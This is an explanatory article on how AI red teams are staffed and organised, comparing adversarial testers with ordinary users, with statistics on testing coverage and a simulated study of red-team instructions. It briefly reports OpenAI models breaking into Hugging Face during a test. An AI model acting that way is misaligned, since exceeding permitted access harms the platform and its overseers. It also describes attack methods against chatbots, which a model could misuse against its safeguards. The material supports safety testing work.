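# How AI red teams are staffed, and whether adversarial testers should be separate from ordinary users

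## What a red team does and what separation means

An AI red team is a group of people assigned to make an AI system fail or cause harm, so that somebody can fix the fault before it hurts anyone. Testers learn what a chatbot must not do, then try to get it to do that, mostly by typing messages to it. They change their approach when it refuses, and write down what happened. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have all run such exercises, with testers ranging from company lawyers to chemists and biosecurity specialists. Developers have no agreed practice for choosing these testers, or for deciding how separate they should be from the people who build the system and the people who use it.

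The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *Red Team Blue Team Approach* describes a red team that imitates a potential attacker with the organisation's permission, a blue team that defends, and a neutral white team that referees. With AI systems, the blue team also repairs what the red team finds. Kumar, Zunger and colleagues (2025), drawing on tests of more than 100 generative AI products at Microsoft, describe a red team that only identifies risks and leaves the repairs to the product teams, who build the systems and are responsible for releasing them. The roles can also overlap. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who worked in or close to red teaming. One described a routine of simulating attacks, analysing the results and then drawing up the suggested improvements himself.

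An ordinary user is a person who uses the system to get something done, with no instruction to break it. This definition depends on what the person has been asked to do, whatever their background. A tester at an outsourcing firm told Ren and colleagues that his company recruits "high-quality users", places them among its professional red teamers and gives them the disruptive work. Those users became adversarial testers, or members of a red team, when they took the assignment. A professional hacker who asks a chatbot to plan a holiday is an ordinary user while doing so.

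A finding is one reported failure, with the evidence someone else needs to reproduce it. Attempts and findings are easy to confuse in published figures. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compares six exercises, one of which led to the release of 38,961 recorded attacks. A recorded attack counts as a finding only if the system failed and the record is good enough for someone else to reproduce the failure.

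### Tests that resemble red teaming

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, so different models' scores can be compared. A red teamer chooses each question after reading the last answer, so two teams testing the same model will ask different questions. This is why Kumar and colleagues list "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking" among their eight lessons. It also limits what anyone can conclude when a red team finds nothing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that there are none.

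Red teaming and safety benchmarking feed into each other. According to Frontier Model Forum's *What is red teaming?*, a brief from an industry body of AI developers, the examples that Microsoft's testers collected on the Bing Chat assistant became the starting point for larger measurement datasets. Automated attacks have also blurred the line between the two methods. Google DeepMind, for instance, had one language model write test questions for another, while a scoring model picked out the harmful replies. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) makes the same point about automated approaches in general.

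Penetration testing is harder to distinguish from red teaming, because both rely on skilled people looking for a way in. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two by breadth in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*. A penetration tester looks for openings in a target and measures the risk they pose, whereas a red team examines the whole organisation, including its people and procedures. "My job as a red-teamer was not to attack models," one security practitioner told them, but to tell an organisation that it needed a risk assessment. By that standard, much AI red teaming is closer to penetration testing, since most of it consists of people prompting an existing model.

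An audit checks a system against a stated standard and ends in a verdict. Feffer and colleagues cite an older warning from the security literature that red teaming "is not an audit". If people treat it as one, they may share less about possible weaknesses, presumably because they expect to be graded.

Software firms also commonly have staff try out their own product before release. Staff who do this are ordinary users who work for the company. They become a red team when someone gives them the job of finding failures, as Microsoft did with Bing Chat. More than 50 specialists from across the company worked in weekly rounds on chosen features and risk areas, and documented what they found. Beta testing, in which a small group of users gets a feature early, is as open-ended as staff trials. CSET suggests it as a supplement to red teaming because it could show the red team how people behave with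 the system.

### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the red in "red team" to *Kriegsspiel*, a war game Prussian officers adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for their own side and red for the enemy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces it to the Soviet Union instead. By the 1960s the US military used "red team" for those who played the Soviet side in its planning exercises. In the 1980s the National Security Agency applied the idea to computing, with independent evaluators who played the attacker against classified systems. Many people with the right skills were hackers, and companies at that time were more likely to threaten them than to reward them. Singh and colleagues describe how hackers slowly moved into respectable employment: members of the hacker group L0pht testified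 before the US Senate in 1998, and by the early 2010s Google and Facebook ran bug bounties, standing offers to pay anyone who reports a valid flaw. Throughout this period, the main worry in computer security was unauthorized access.

Red teams at first treated AI as another system to attack. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed extending red-team exercises to it, and Microsoft's AI red team, formed the same year, started with security flaws. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the meaning widened, and red teams now also try to provoke models into hateful, biased or false answers. More than 2,000 volunteers did this to the largest language models at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 adopted the wider meaning, listing "harmful or discriminatory outputs" among the flaws that a red team should look for.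 The US government has since rescinded the order, but the usage has stayed. Gillespie and colleagues attribute the change to the fact that a user might draw a harmful answer out of a model on purpose or by accident. Red teams therefore have to consider ordinary users too, which is difficult because the practice developed around enemies. A practitioner told Singh and colleagues that "nobody knows how to red-team for normal users."

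Specialists still disagree about whether red teaming must involve imitating an adversary. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, call this its defining feature and want AI red teams to merge with computer-security red teams. They cite a review in which none of 69 papers on computer-security red teams reported an attack on an AI component, and none of 99 papers on AI red teams reported the planning stage that comes before a security engagement. Majumdar and colleagues think the security field has narrowed what began as an exercise in critical thinking. They want a team to ask what it did, or did not do, that could lead to failure under real conditions.

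This dispute affects who should be on a red team. If the team must imitate an attacker, its members need an attacker's skills, and a nurse has little to offer unless the attacker would need medical knowledge. If the team must work out how a system could fail on a hospital ward, there is good reason to include a nurse. Defining a red team by its assignment, to make the system fail or cause harm, is compatible with both views.

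### A nurse, a security specialist and an engineer

In a hypothetical case, a software company builds an assistant that summarizes a hospital patient's clinical notes for the next shift. A nurse employed by the hospital uses it to hand over her patients at the end of the day. A security specialist from the company's red team spends the same evening trying to make it fail. The engineer who built it runs it to see whether it works.

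The nurse probably notices first that the summary could weaken her handover, because it opens with the history of the admission and leaves that afternoon's change of dose to the last line, which a tired colleague may not reach. Nothing in the summary is false, so someone who didn't know which line mattered might see no fault in it.

The security specialist may well be that person. She first thinks about whether the assistant ever shows one patient's details to staff who are looking after another, and whether someone with no clinical role can get access to it. The nurse has no reason to wonder about either, since she has a login and a list of patients and wants to finish her shift.

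The engineer notices causes first. If a summary stops halfway through a hospital stay, he guesses that the notes exceeded the length the system can take in, and he can check this in minutes. But he is used to giving the assistant notes in the tidy format he designed it for, and notes from a busy ward are not that tidy. These are guesses about three plausible people, and real testers may not divide so neatly.

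### Task, team and employer

The nurse and the security specialist have different instructions, employers and training. If the nurse catches something the specialist missed, any of these differences could explain it. People who talk about a "separate" red team tend to conflate such differences, three of which need to be distinguished.

Separation of task means that some people have instructions to use the system and others to break it. Separation of team means that the testers are not the people who build the system. Separation of employer means that the testers are outside testers, who work for an organisation other than the developer. An organisation can have any one of these without the other two.

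As an example of separation by task alone, suppose the software company takes two engineers from the product team and asks one to write handovers for a ward with the assistant and the other to make the assistant fail. They have the same manager, are on the same payroll, and both helped build the assistant, so only their instructions differ.

Kumar and colleagues describe an arrangement at Microsoft that comes close to separation of team alone. The red team is separate from the product teams but within the same company. It plays both attackers and ordinary users, so Microsoft has not divided the two tasks between different groups.

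Testers can be separate in employer alone, although outsiders are usually not builders. A consultancy might place its staff in the product team, where they write part of the assistant, use it in the morning and attack it in the afternoon. They would be in the engineer's position except that another company employs them. A hospital told only that "an outside firm" had tested the assistant would learn very little about how separate the testers were.

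Some organisations have none of the three. Three of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed were engineers who also worked as red teamers. One described colleagues who monitor their app and test its performance, divide up the day's simulated attacks, and then identify where and how to fix the problems. Ren and colleagues attribute this combining of roles partly to limited resources, and a small company may see no alternative.

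OpenAI's testing of GPT-4 lies near the other extreme. The Frontier Model Forum reports that the company recruited 41 outside researchers and professionals to probe early versions for risks. OpenAI still chose the people and the subject areas, so outside testers are not necessarily free of a developer's control. None of the three separations determines who reads the testers' reports or sets their pay.

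The reasons for wanting each separation also differ, and people who argue for one often think they have argued for all of them. People instructed to attack a system may find faults that people using it for work never meet. That would be a reason to make attacking a separate task, which the two engineers from the product team could do. The worry that builders cannot see past their own assumptions calls for testers who did not build the system, though they could work for the same company. If a hospital suspects the software company of playing down what its own staff report, reorganizing staff within the company will not address that concern.

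Anyone who wants the hospital assistant tested therefore has to decide who should test it and which people the company should keep apart. They could get one decision right and the other wrong.

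## Who is recruited to test AI systems

The software company behind the hospital assistant could have its own security staff test it, contract a few nurses and pharmacists, hire several hundred people online by the task, invite the public to try at an event, or have an engineer run a second AI system to attack the assistant. AI developers have used all five sources of testers, sometimes several for the same product. Testers tend to find the kinds of faults they were chosen and briefed to look for, so the choice of testers and the instructions they receive largely determine what a red team reports.

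### In-house specialists

Google's AI Red Team begins an exercise by deciding who the imagined attacker is, what he can do and what he wants, and then plans the attack as he would, according to Fabian and Rosenblatt's *How Google Does It* (2026). The attacker may work for a foreign government or a criminal gang, or he may be a malicious employee.

Google wants people who know computer security and people who know AI, and combines the two where it can. If an attack on a model first requires access to Google's internal systems, the AI team works with the company's older red team to get it. Academic credentials seem to matter less. Fabian, who directs red teaming at Google, and Rosenblatt consider an attacker's mindset the most important asset, and they point out that many attacks don't require a doctorate. They think attacking AI is more like social engineering (conning people) than exploiting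 a fault in code.

Tori Westerhoff, who leads red-team operations at Microsoft, trained in cognitive neuroscience, then worked as a national-security consultant and a virtual-reality strategist. In Microsoft Research's podcast series *AI Testing and Evaluation*, she says neuroscience led her into the field because so much of attacking a chatbot is manipulation. Her team tests products before anyone outside the company can use them. For each product, the testers work out what data and tools it can access and how much people will trust it, then target whatever could do the most damage.

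In-house testers can examine a whole product, which is an advantage if Fabian and Rosenblatt are right that the vast majority of AI security problems appear only once a model is part of a product and can act. As permanent staff, they can also test it again when it changes. It is harder to establish what they miss, because both accounts come from people describing their own teams, and neither includes a headcount, the hours spent on a product or a tally of findings.

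However, the way these teams work leaves some gaps. Google forbids its testers to touch real customer data, so they set up synthetic accounts and attack those. The rule is surely right, but a synthetic account contains only what somebody thought to put in it. The software company's security specialist, working with invented patients, would probably never see notes as messy as those from a real ward. At Microsoft, Westerhoff credits colleagues outside her team with knowing how customers use a product.

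Language is another likely gap. A speaker in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that about a billion people now have AI systems, in at least tens of languages. The speaker thought that developers' own testing teams probably do not include fluent speakers of all of them.

### Outside experts

OpenAI chooses outside testers according to the risks a model might pose. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how staff first ask what the risks are, who might be harmed and who might cause the harm, then look for experts in the relevant fields. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the possibility that the model might act on its own or seek power. For DALL-E 3, which generates images, it focused more on misleading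 pictures and biased depictions of people.

OpenAI also considers testers' age, gender, location and languages. It has held an open call for experts from various fields to join a Red Teaming Network (OpenAI, 2023).

OpenAI often gives testers open-ended instructions when it wants to discover new risks. To check a known risk, it may name the area to test, describe the attacker they should imagine and prescribe a format for the results. Testers typically record their exchange with the model, the type of problem, a risk rating and their reasons for the rating.

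The outside testers of GPT-4 worked over six months, according to the Financial Times (2023). In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), some testers said they now had far less time with a model before its release, in some cases days instead of weeks.

Experts are worth recruiting mainly because they can judge a model's answers. A GPT-4 tester named White told the Financial Times that he had used the model to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon. A layperson given the same answer could not have known whether it was dangerous or nonsense. But testers don't always need expertise. Red teaming of GPT-4o's speech mode revealed that the model sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's voice, which anyone could have noticed.

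The weak point of this approach is the list of risks. OpenAI's staff write the first version because they know the model best, and outside experts may widen it later, but OpenAI won't recruit an expert for a risk that no one has thought of. Ahmad and colleagues also expect testing to get harder, because as models give more expert answers, testers will need more knowledge to judge whether those answers are dangerous.

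Their case for outside experts rests on examples like the ones above. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) contains a similar argument, that outsiders think of new ways to probe a system and can assess its risks more precisely. The argument is plausible, but neither source reports how many problems the experts found that staff had missed, so it is hard to know how much the experts add.

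### Crowdworkers and volunteers

The 38,961 recorded attacks mentioned earlier came from crowdworkers, people hired online for short, paid tasks. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic recruited 324 of them in the United States, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform. Anthropic asked them to "make the AI behave badly" and gave them a short list of example topics. It also asked them to stick to one topic per conversation, avoid obvious profanity and choose subjects they could tolerate, but it did not tell them what counted as harmful. After each exchange they saw two possible replies and picked the worse one, and at the end they rated their own success.

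Each task consisted of five conversations, most of them four turns or shorter. Workers could finish at least two tasks an hour, spending at most six minutes on each conversation. At that pace, the whole collection took no more than about 3,900 hours of work.

The workers rated about 35% of their own attacks as successful, but that figure is uncertain. Ganguli and colleagues had three other people rate each of 1,000 transcripts, and the raters often disagreed about whether an attack had worked. Agreement among all the raters, including the original workers, was 0.32 on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure.

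About 50 of the 324 people who tested the model produced roughly 80% of the attacks, so a reader who sees only the total will probably overestimate the range of ideas tried. Some workers were also much better at attacking the model than others. The crowd was not a cross-section of the country either. Of the 115 workers who answered a demographic survey, one identified as Hispanic, Latino or Spanish. Because the data were anonymous, the researchers could not examine whether workers' backgrounds affected what they tried.

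Reviewers labelled a sample of the attacks by topic, and most concerned discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying or unethical conduct such as lying and cheating. Attacks aimed at unethical conduct succeeded relatively often, perhaps because they were subtler. A person can recognise all of these harms without special training, but Ganguli and colleagues could not tell whether the workers were able to judge answers about weapons or drug chemistry. Some workers also reused one question with a few words changed, which payment by the task encourages.

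No worker tried to misuse the models' coding ability, though the models had learned partly from computer code. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, also found successful types of attack that appear nowhere in the crowd's data. These gaps may be due partly to the workers' instructions as well as their lack of expertise. Ganguli and colleagues could have mentioned code in the instructions, but chose not to because they wanted to leave room for creativity.

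Organizers have even less control over who volunteers at a public event. At DEF CON 31, a hacker conference held in 2023, more than 2,000 people volunteered rather than being picked by an employer for their knowledge of a field. Since they chose to attend and take part, they were presumably keener on breaking things than the average chatbot user.

An event like this puts many people in front of the same models within a few days. This works well for finding harms that anyone can spot, and it lets organisers see whether strangers keep running into the same failure. It works badly for slow testing, because visitors have to give up their seats even when they have found something promising. A specialist in drug interactions, for example, might attend, but the organisers can't count on it. Like Anthropic's figure of 324, attendance figures are also easy to misread, because they measure how many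 people took part but don't show how many different things those people tried.

### Automated attackers and the people who run them

An automated attacker is usually a language model that writes an attack, reads the reply and tries again. Staff choose the model and give it written instructions, much as they would brief a person. It doesn't get tired or bored, and it can produce more attacks than any group of people could.

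Automated attackers have tended either to repeat known attacks or to come up with new ones that don't work, according to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024). To increase variety, OpenAI's researchers had one model brainstorm goals and trained another to pursue them, rewarding it for succeeding and for differing from its earlier attempts. They report that the attacks became more varied and still worked, though OpenAI was assessing its own method.

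Automation has changed what human testers do. Testers explored DALL-E 3 freely and found areas where its safeguards were weak, such as images that could spread misinformation. OpenAI then had GPT-4 generate many more prompts based on theirs, and used a classifier to check whether the system had handled each one properly. This left the testers to find new kinds of failure, while OpenAI's staff had to decide what to do about cases that no existing policy covered. Ahmad and colleagues hope that automation will let human testers concentrate on the areas where they are most valuable.

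Companies without a red team can now buy Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent, a product that includes many of the methods Microsoft's own red team uses. Google is putting a lot of effort into automated attacks because real attackers already use AI to work faster and on a larger scale.

So far, models seem much better at carrying out a test than at deciding what is worth testing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, asked models to design new evaluations, and the METR staff who scored them considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. The exercise was part of a wider update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Designing an evaluation is not quite the same job as planning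 an attack, but both require thinking of failures that nobody has listed yet. The result dates from November 2026 and may not hold for long.

### What the instructions change

The wording of red-teaming instructions deserves attention if people increasingly write them and leave the attacking to a model. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) begins by reviewing 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. The instructions varied along thirteen dimensions, including length, the range of harms covered, whether they included examples and whether they defined harm. Some exercises gave testers thirty minutes and others two weeks.

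The researchers then ran a simulation in which an AI model played the red teamer and only the instructions varied. They took five real sets of instructions that organisations had written for human testers, including Anthropic's from 2022. A model rewrote each set for three types of harm (to a person's autonomy, body or mind) and three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. The levels ranged from naming only the type of harm to naming one specific act. The AI red teamer wrote 100 attacks from each version and refined them by a fixed procedure. The researchers ran all of them against five models, for 22,500 attacks in total. Another AI model judged the replies, of which 20,812 were usable.

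| What varied in the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Level of detail about the harm | broad 18.3%, intermediate 16.1%, precise 17.3% |
| Length | short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | with 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Explicit definition of harm | with 15.1%, without 18.7% |

In the simulation, the effect of telling testers more precisely what harm to look for depended on the type of harm. Precise instructions worked best for psychological harm, but for physical harm and harm to autonomy, attacks succeeded less often as the instructions became more precise. Against GLM-5.2, one of the better-guarded models, attacks aimed at physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named the harm broadly and 5.3% when they named a specific act, apparently because the specific request triggered the model's safeguards.

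Examples may have helped by giving the attacker a pattern to copy. The researchers suspect that formal definitions hindered attacks by making refusals more likely.

Feffer, Qian and colleagues conclude that the type of harm named in the instructions mattered nearly as much as which model was attacked. In their statistical model, a typical change of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, and a typical change of target model shifted them by 1.31. This may slightly overstate the effect of instructions, since some harms may be easier to elicit than others however the request is worded. The four properties in the table together explained only about 6% of the variation in whether an attack succeeded.

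The study has other limitations. No human testers took part, and people may not react to a medium-length briefing as a language model does. The researchers assigned the type of harm and the level of detail themselves, so those comparisons are proper experiments. But whether the instructions contained examples or definitions depended on which of the five originals they came from, and the originals also differed in other ways. A single AI judge scored everything. The main patterns were the same when the researchers repeated the work with a more capable model as the attacker, and again with that model as the target.

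Despite these limits, the study is a good reason to ask for a red team's instructions whenever a company reports that the team found little. If the instructions never mentioned code, as in Anthropic's exercise, readers can't infer anything about the model from the lack of findings about code.

These figures are not a fair comparison of people with machines. Anthropic's crowdworkers succeeded about one time in three and the simulated attacker about one time in six, but the crowdworkers rated their own attempts and were attacking models from 2022. The simulated attacker faced newer models, and a separate judge scored its attempts on a strict scale.

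The effort is also hard to compare. Anthropic's workers may have spent up to 3,900 hours typing. The simulated attacker required none of that work, but researchers had to choose the model, set up the procedure and read some of the results. A fair comparison would test people and machines on the same system, with the same goals, budget and judge. Ganguli and colleagues said in 2022 that they planned to compare the two approaches directly.

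### Estimating what two teams have missed

Suppose the software company has two teams test the hospital assistant separately. The first reports 30 flaws and the second reports 24, with 12 appearing on both lists. The company knows of 42 different flaws, since 30 + 24 − 12 = 42. It can also use the overlap to estimate roughly how many flaws neither team has found.

Ecologists count fish in a lake the same way: they mark the first catch, release it and see how many marked fish turn up in the second. If n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of findings from the two teams, and m is the number they have in common, the estimated total is

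N = n₁ × n₂ / m

The second team found 12 of the first team's 30 flaws, or 40%. If it is equally good at finding all the others, its 24 findings are 40% of all the flaws, so the total is 60. The two teams have found 42 between them, which leaves 18 undiscovered.

The estimate would be 90 with 8 findings in common and 45 with 16, so it depends heavily on who decides whether two reports describe the same flaw. With a chatbot, that is often a matter of opinion. Both teams also have to test the same version of the system.

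A more serious problem is the assumption that the second team is no more likely to find a flaw the first team found than one it missed. Some flaws are easy to find, and both teams are likely to find those. Suppose the assistant has 100 flaws, 20 easy and 80 hard, and each team has a 90% chance of finding each easy flaw and a 10% chance of finding each hard one. On average, each team reports 26 flaws, 18 easy and 8 hard. About 17 flaws will appear in both reports, nearly all of them easy. The formula gives 26 × 26 / 17, or about 40 flaws in total. The company knows of 35, so it concludes that about five are left, when the real number is 65.

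The estimate is too low when the flaws one team is more likely to find are also the ones the other team is more likely to find. The overlap, m, is then larger than it would be for independent teams, and because the estimate divides by m, it comes out smaller. This problem is likely with two teams that have the same training and instructions, or with two runs of the same automated attacker. A large overlap between them may look reassuring but mean only that they searched in the same places.

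The calculation leaves out flaws that neither team could recognise. If the assistant had another 40 flaws that only a nurse would notice, two teams of security specialists could still report 30 and 24 findings with 12 in common, and the estimate would remain 60.

Teams that look for different things make the estimate too high rather than too low. A nurse and a security specialist may share so few findings that the estimate becomes absurdly high, and if they share none, the formula gives no result. It is safest to treat the estimate from two similar teams as a minimum.

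### Too few evaluators

A company that wants two good teams may struggle to hire enough people for one. In August 2026 METR had 35 staff and was offering salaries of up to $503,000. Its head, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that the team would ideally be many times larger, and that METR could raise the money to grow but could not find enough people, as the Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, METR's most immediate concern is that too few people are learning to evaluate AI systems independently for the field to keep up.

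By October METR still had fewer than 50 full-time employees, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). A single investigation takes up a noticeable part of a staff this small. Two METR employees and a contractor worked on the report on how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test that summer.

Demand for evaluators has meanwhile grown quickly. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring outside evaluators into their companies, and California passed two laws on the subject. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) cites guidelines from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, that list the experts needed for proper evaluation, including specialists in privacy, cybersecurity, mental health, bias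 and physical safety. An organisation the size of METR could hardly employ specialists in all these fields, even if it could hire anyone it wanted.

People in the field disagree about what is holding it back. Barnes says it is a shortage of talent, while Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money". They may have different organisations in mind. METR received commitments of around $71 million in six months, far more than most small evaluators can expect to raise.

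Vals AI, a for-profit company that measures how well models do industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026, so companies can evidently hire some kinds of evaluator. Hiring is probably harder for METR because it needs researchers who can investigate behaviour that nobody has tested for.

Buyers also have trouble recognising competent evaluators. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". Nobody accredits these firms, so a large company tends to call one of a few well-known ones, which then get busier. Fathom, a policy nonprofit, has a stake in this argument because it helped draft a federal bill under which the government would recognise independent evaluators. But the problem Brown describes would explain how the best-known evaluators can be short of staff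 while capable people elsewhere go unnoticed. For example, a nurse who had spent a year testing clinical chatbots would have no recognised qualification to show a hospital.

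## What ordinary users find and what attackers find

Ordinary users and adversarial testers choose their requests differently. Suppose nurses use a hospital's AI assistant for a week to hand over their patients, while a security specialist tries to make it fail. The nurses ask for whatever the ward needs, so unusual requests seldom come up, while the specialist asks for whatever she thinks is most likely to go wrong.

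The nurses' conversations are a sample from the usage distribution, which is how often each kind of request occurs in ordinary use. If 2 of their 1,000 conversations go wrong, the company can expect very roughly 2 in 1,000 to go wrong after release. The specialist is searching for failures, so if 3 of her 40 attempts succeed, the company learns that a flaw exists and how to reproduce it, but not how often nurses will encounter it. For this reason, *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) gives red teaming the job of identifying failures and field testing, in which people use the system normally, the job of determining how widespread they are.

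Testers who pretend to be users don't produce the same sample of questions as real users. NORC's *THIA Red-Teaming Summary* (2026) describes tests of a health assistant for people who care for older adults. All five testers were NORC staff, and some were non-technical employees playing a role. Such testers may notice things that specialists miss, but they ask what they imagine a caregiver would ask, so how often they encounter problems depends on their imagination as well as on the assistant.

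### The chance of finding a flaw

If a flaw appears in a proportion q of conversations, one conversation misses it with probability 1 − q, and n independent conversations all miss it with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^n

The formula also works for attacks, with q as the proportion of attempts that trigger the flaw. The same flaw can have very different values of q for ordinary users and attackers.

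Suppose the hospital assistant has two flaws. Flaw A makes it leave out a drug listed in the notes under an old brand name, which happens in 1 of 10,000 ordinary conversations. Flaw B makes it show one patient's record to someone caring for a different patient. A skilled attacker triggers flaw B in 1 of 100 attempts, but ordinary users trigger it in only 1 of 10 million conversations. The company can afford either 5,000 ordinary conversations or 500 attacks.

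| Testing | Chance of finding flaw A | Chance of finding flaw B |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 ordinary conversations | 0.39 | 0.0005 |
| 500 attacks | below 0.05 | 0.99 |

The attackers would have a 0.05 chance of finding flaw A if they encountered it as often as nurses do. Their chance is probably lower, because people looking for a way into patient records have little reason to request a routine handover.

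A bigger budget has limited benefit. The company would need about 30,000 ordinary conversations for a 95% chance of finding flaw A, which a large hospital group could manage. For the same chance of finding flaw B, it would need about 30 million ordinary conversations or about 300 attacks. More attacks would not find flaw A if no attacker mentions an old brand name.

### What a run without failures proves

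Now suppose that 5,000 ordinary conversations produce no failures at all. The failure rate could still be above zero, because a rare failure can easily stay out of a sample of that size. The usual approach is to find the highest rate that would still give a clean run 5% of the time:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so

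q ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the company can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 5,000 conversations, that limit is 6 in 10,000. If hospitals hold 100,000 conversations a day with the assistant, the result is consistent with up to 60 failures a day. Flaw A alone would cause ten a day, and a test of this size would miss it 61% of the time.

Like red teaming, ordinary use can't rule out faults, because the bound is only a limit on how often the assistant fails. Bertolino and Strigini, in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, make an exception only for a test of every possible input. The bound also holds only if the conversations resemble later use and are independent of one another, so 5,000 handovers by one nurse on one ward would not be enough. The software must also stay the same, and somebody has to notice each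 failure.

The same arithmetic is much less useful for attacks. After 500 failed attacks, the company could calculate that fewer than 0.6% of attempts succeed, but only for attempts like those. Attackers adapt to each reply, so their attempts aren't independent, and 500 variations on one poor idea provide little more evidence than one attempt. Like the estimate from two teams' overlapping findings, the figure covers only what the testers were able to find, so a better attacker could still succeed.

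### Which testing leaves the more reliable program

A company usually tests to fix things, so it will want to know which method leaves it with the better product. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) addresses this question for conventional software. It distinguishes operational testing, in which testers draw inputs at the frequencies they expect in real use and wait for failures, from debug testing, in which they look for failures wherever they think the program is likely to break. Red teaming is a kind of debug testing, although most debug testers don't have an attacker in mind.

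Earlier comparisons had mostly measured which method was more likely to reveal at least one failure. Frankl and colleagues compared how often a program would still fail in use after programmers had fixed everything the tests revealed. They did this mathematically because running full test campaigns side by side would have cost too much.

Take a program with a single flaw that causes failures in a proportion q of uses. Each debug test has a chance d of hitting it. After T debug tests, the flaw is still there with probability (1 − d)^T, so the expected failure rate is

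q(1 − d)^T

For operational testing, the expected failure rate from the flaw after T tests is q(1 − q)^T, because each test is as likely to hit the flaw as a user is. The same number of debug tests does better whenever d is greater than q, meaning that a debug test is more likely to hit the flaw than ordinary use is. If debug tests cost more, the company can run fewer of them, so d has to exceed q by enough to make up for the smaller number.

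When a program has several flaws, its expected failure rate is the sum of these terms, and a method that finds more flaws can leave a program that fails more often. In the hospital example, flaw A causes nearly all the failures that users meet. The 5,000 ordinary conversations have a 39% chance of revealing it, so they cut the expected failure rate by about 39%. The 500 attacks almost certainly reveal flaw B, but fixing it cuts the rate by only about 0.1%. In the extreme case, which Frankl and colleagues call the "debugger's nightmare", testers keep finding and fixing flaws but users notice no difference.

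In one of their numerical examples, the method that is more likely to find a flaw is less likely to make the program reliable enough. The program has one large flaw, which causes a failure in 1 of 100 uses, and five small ones, each causing a failure in 1 of 1,000. The goal is to cut the total failure rate from 1.5% to 1%, which means removing either the large flaw or all five small ones. Each method gets six tests. The debug testers run one test in each of six areas of the program, with a 50% chance of hitting each small flaw and a 1% chance of hitting the large one. They find at least one flaw 97% of the time, against 9% for operational testing, but they reach the goal only 4% of the time, against 6% for operational testing.

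Debug testers who were certain to find every small flaw would always reach the goal. With a 70% chance of finding each flaw, they would reach it only 18% of the time.

The better method can also change as testing goes on. In another example, the program has one large flaw that debug testers are good at finding and 19 small ones that they nearly always miss. After 400 tests, debug testing leaves an expected 2.26 failures per 1,000 uses, and operational testing leaves 2.50. The two methods are equal at about 1,318 tests. After 10,000 tests, operational testing has reduced the figure to 0.7, but debug testing has reduced it only to 1.9, because debug testers have removed the large flaw and, on average, almost none of the small ones.

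Frankl and colleagues call some of these cases contrived, and they don't claim that either method is better in general. Debug testing works better when the testers have a good sense of which flaws matter to users and where to find them. It is also the only hope of improving a program that already fails extremely rarely in use, since operational testing would take far too long to produce a failure. But it can't show how reliable the program has become, and the researchers think it unwise to rely on debug testers' own opinion of their skill. They suggest that large developers measure that skill against operational testing from time to time. Cotroneo, Pietrantuono and Russo (2013), in *Combining Operational and Debug Testing for Improving Reliability*, pursued the idea of using both.

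Several of the model's assumptions fit chatbots badly. In the model, the same input always gives the same result, every repair works without causing new failures, and testers notice every failure. A chatbot may answer the same question well one day and badly the next, and retraining it to fix one fault may create another. Operational testing also requires knowing how people will use the system. Frankl and colleagues say that even a rough estimate of this use takes considerable effort. The software company has no record of nurses' questions to the chatbot before its first release.

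More important for red teams, the model leaves out the consequences of a failure. Frankl and colleagues judge a flaw only by how often it makes the program fail. By that measure, flaw B is barely worth fixing, a judgment no hospital would accept.

### Testing the same systems both ways

The US government has tried running both kinds of test on the same AI systems, in a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) divides the work into three levels. Model testing confirms that a system can do what its developer claims. In red teaming, people put the system under stress, and in field testing they use it as they normally would.

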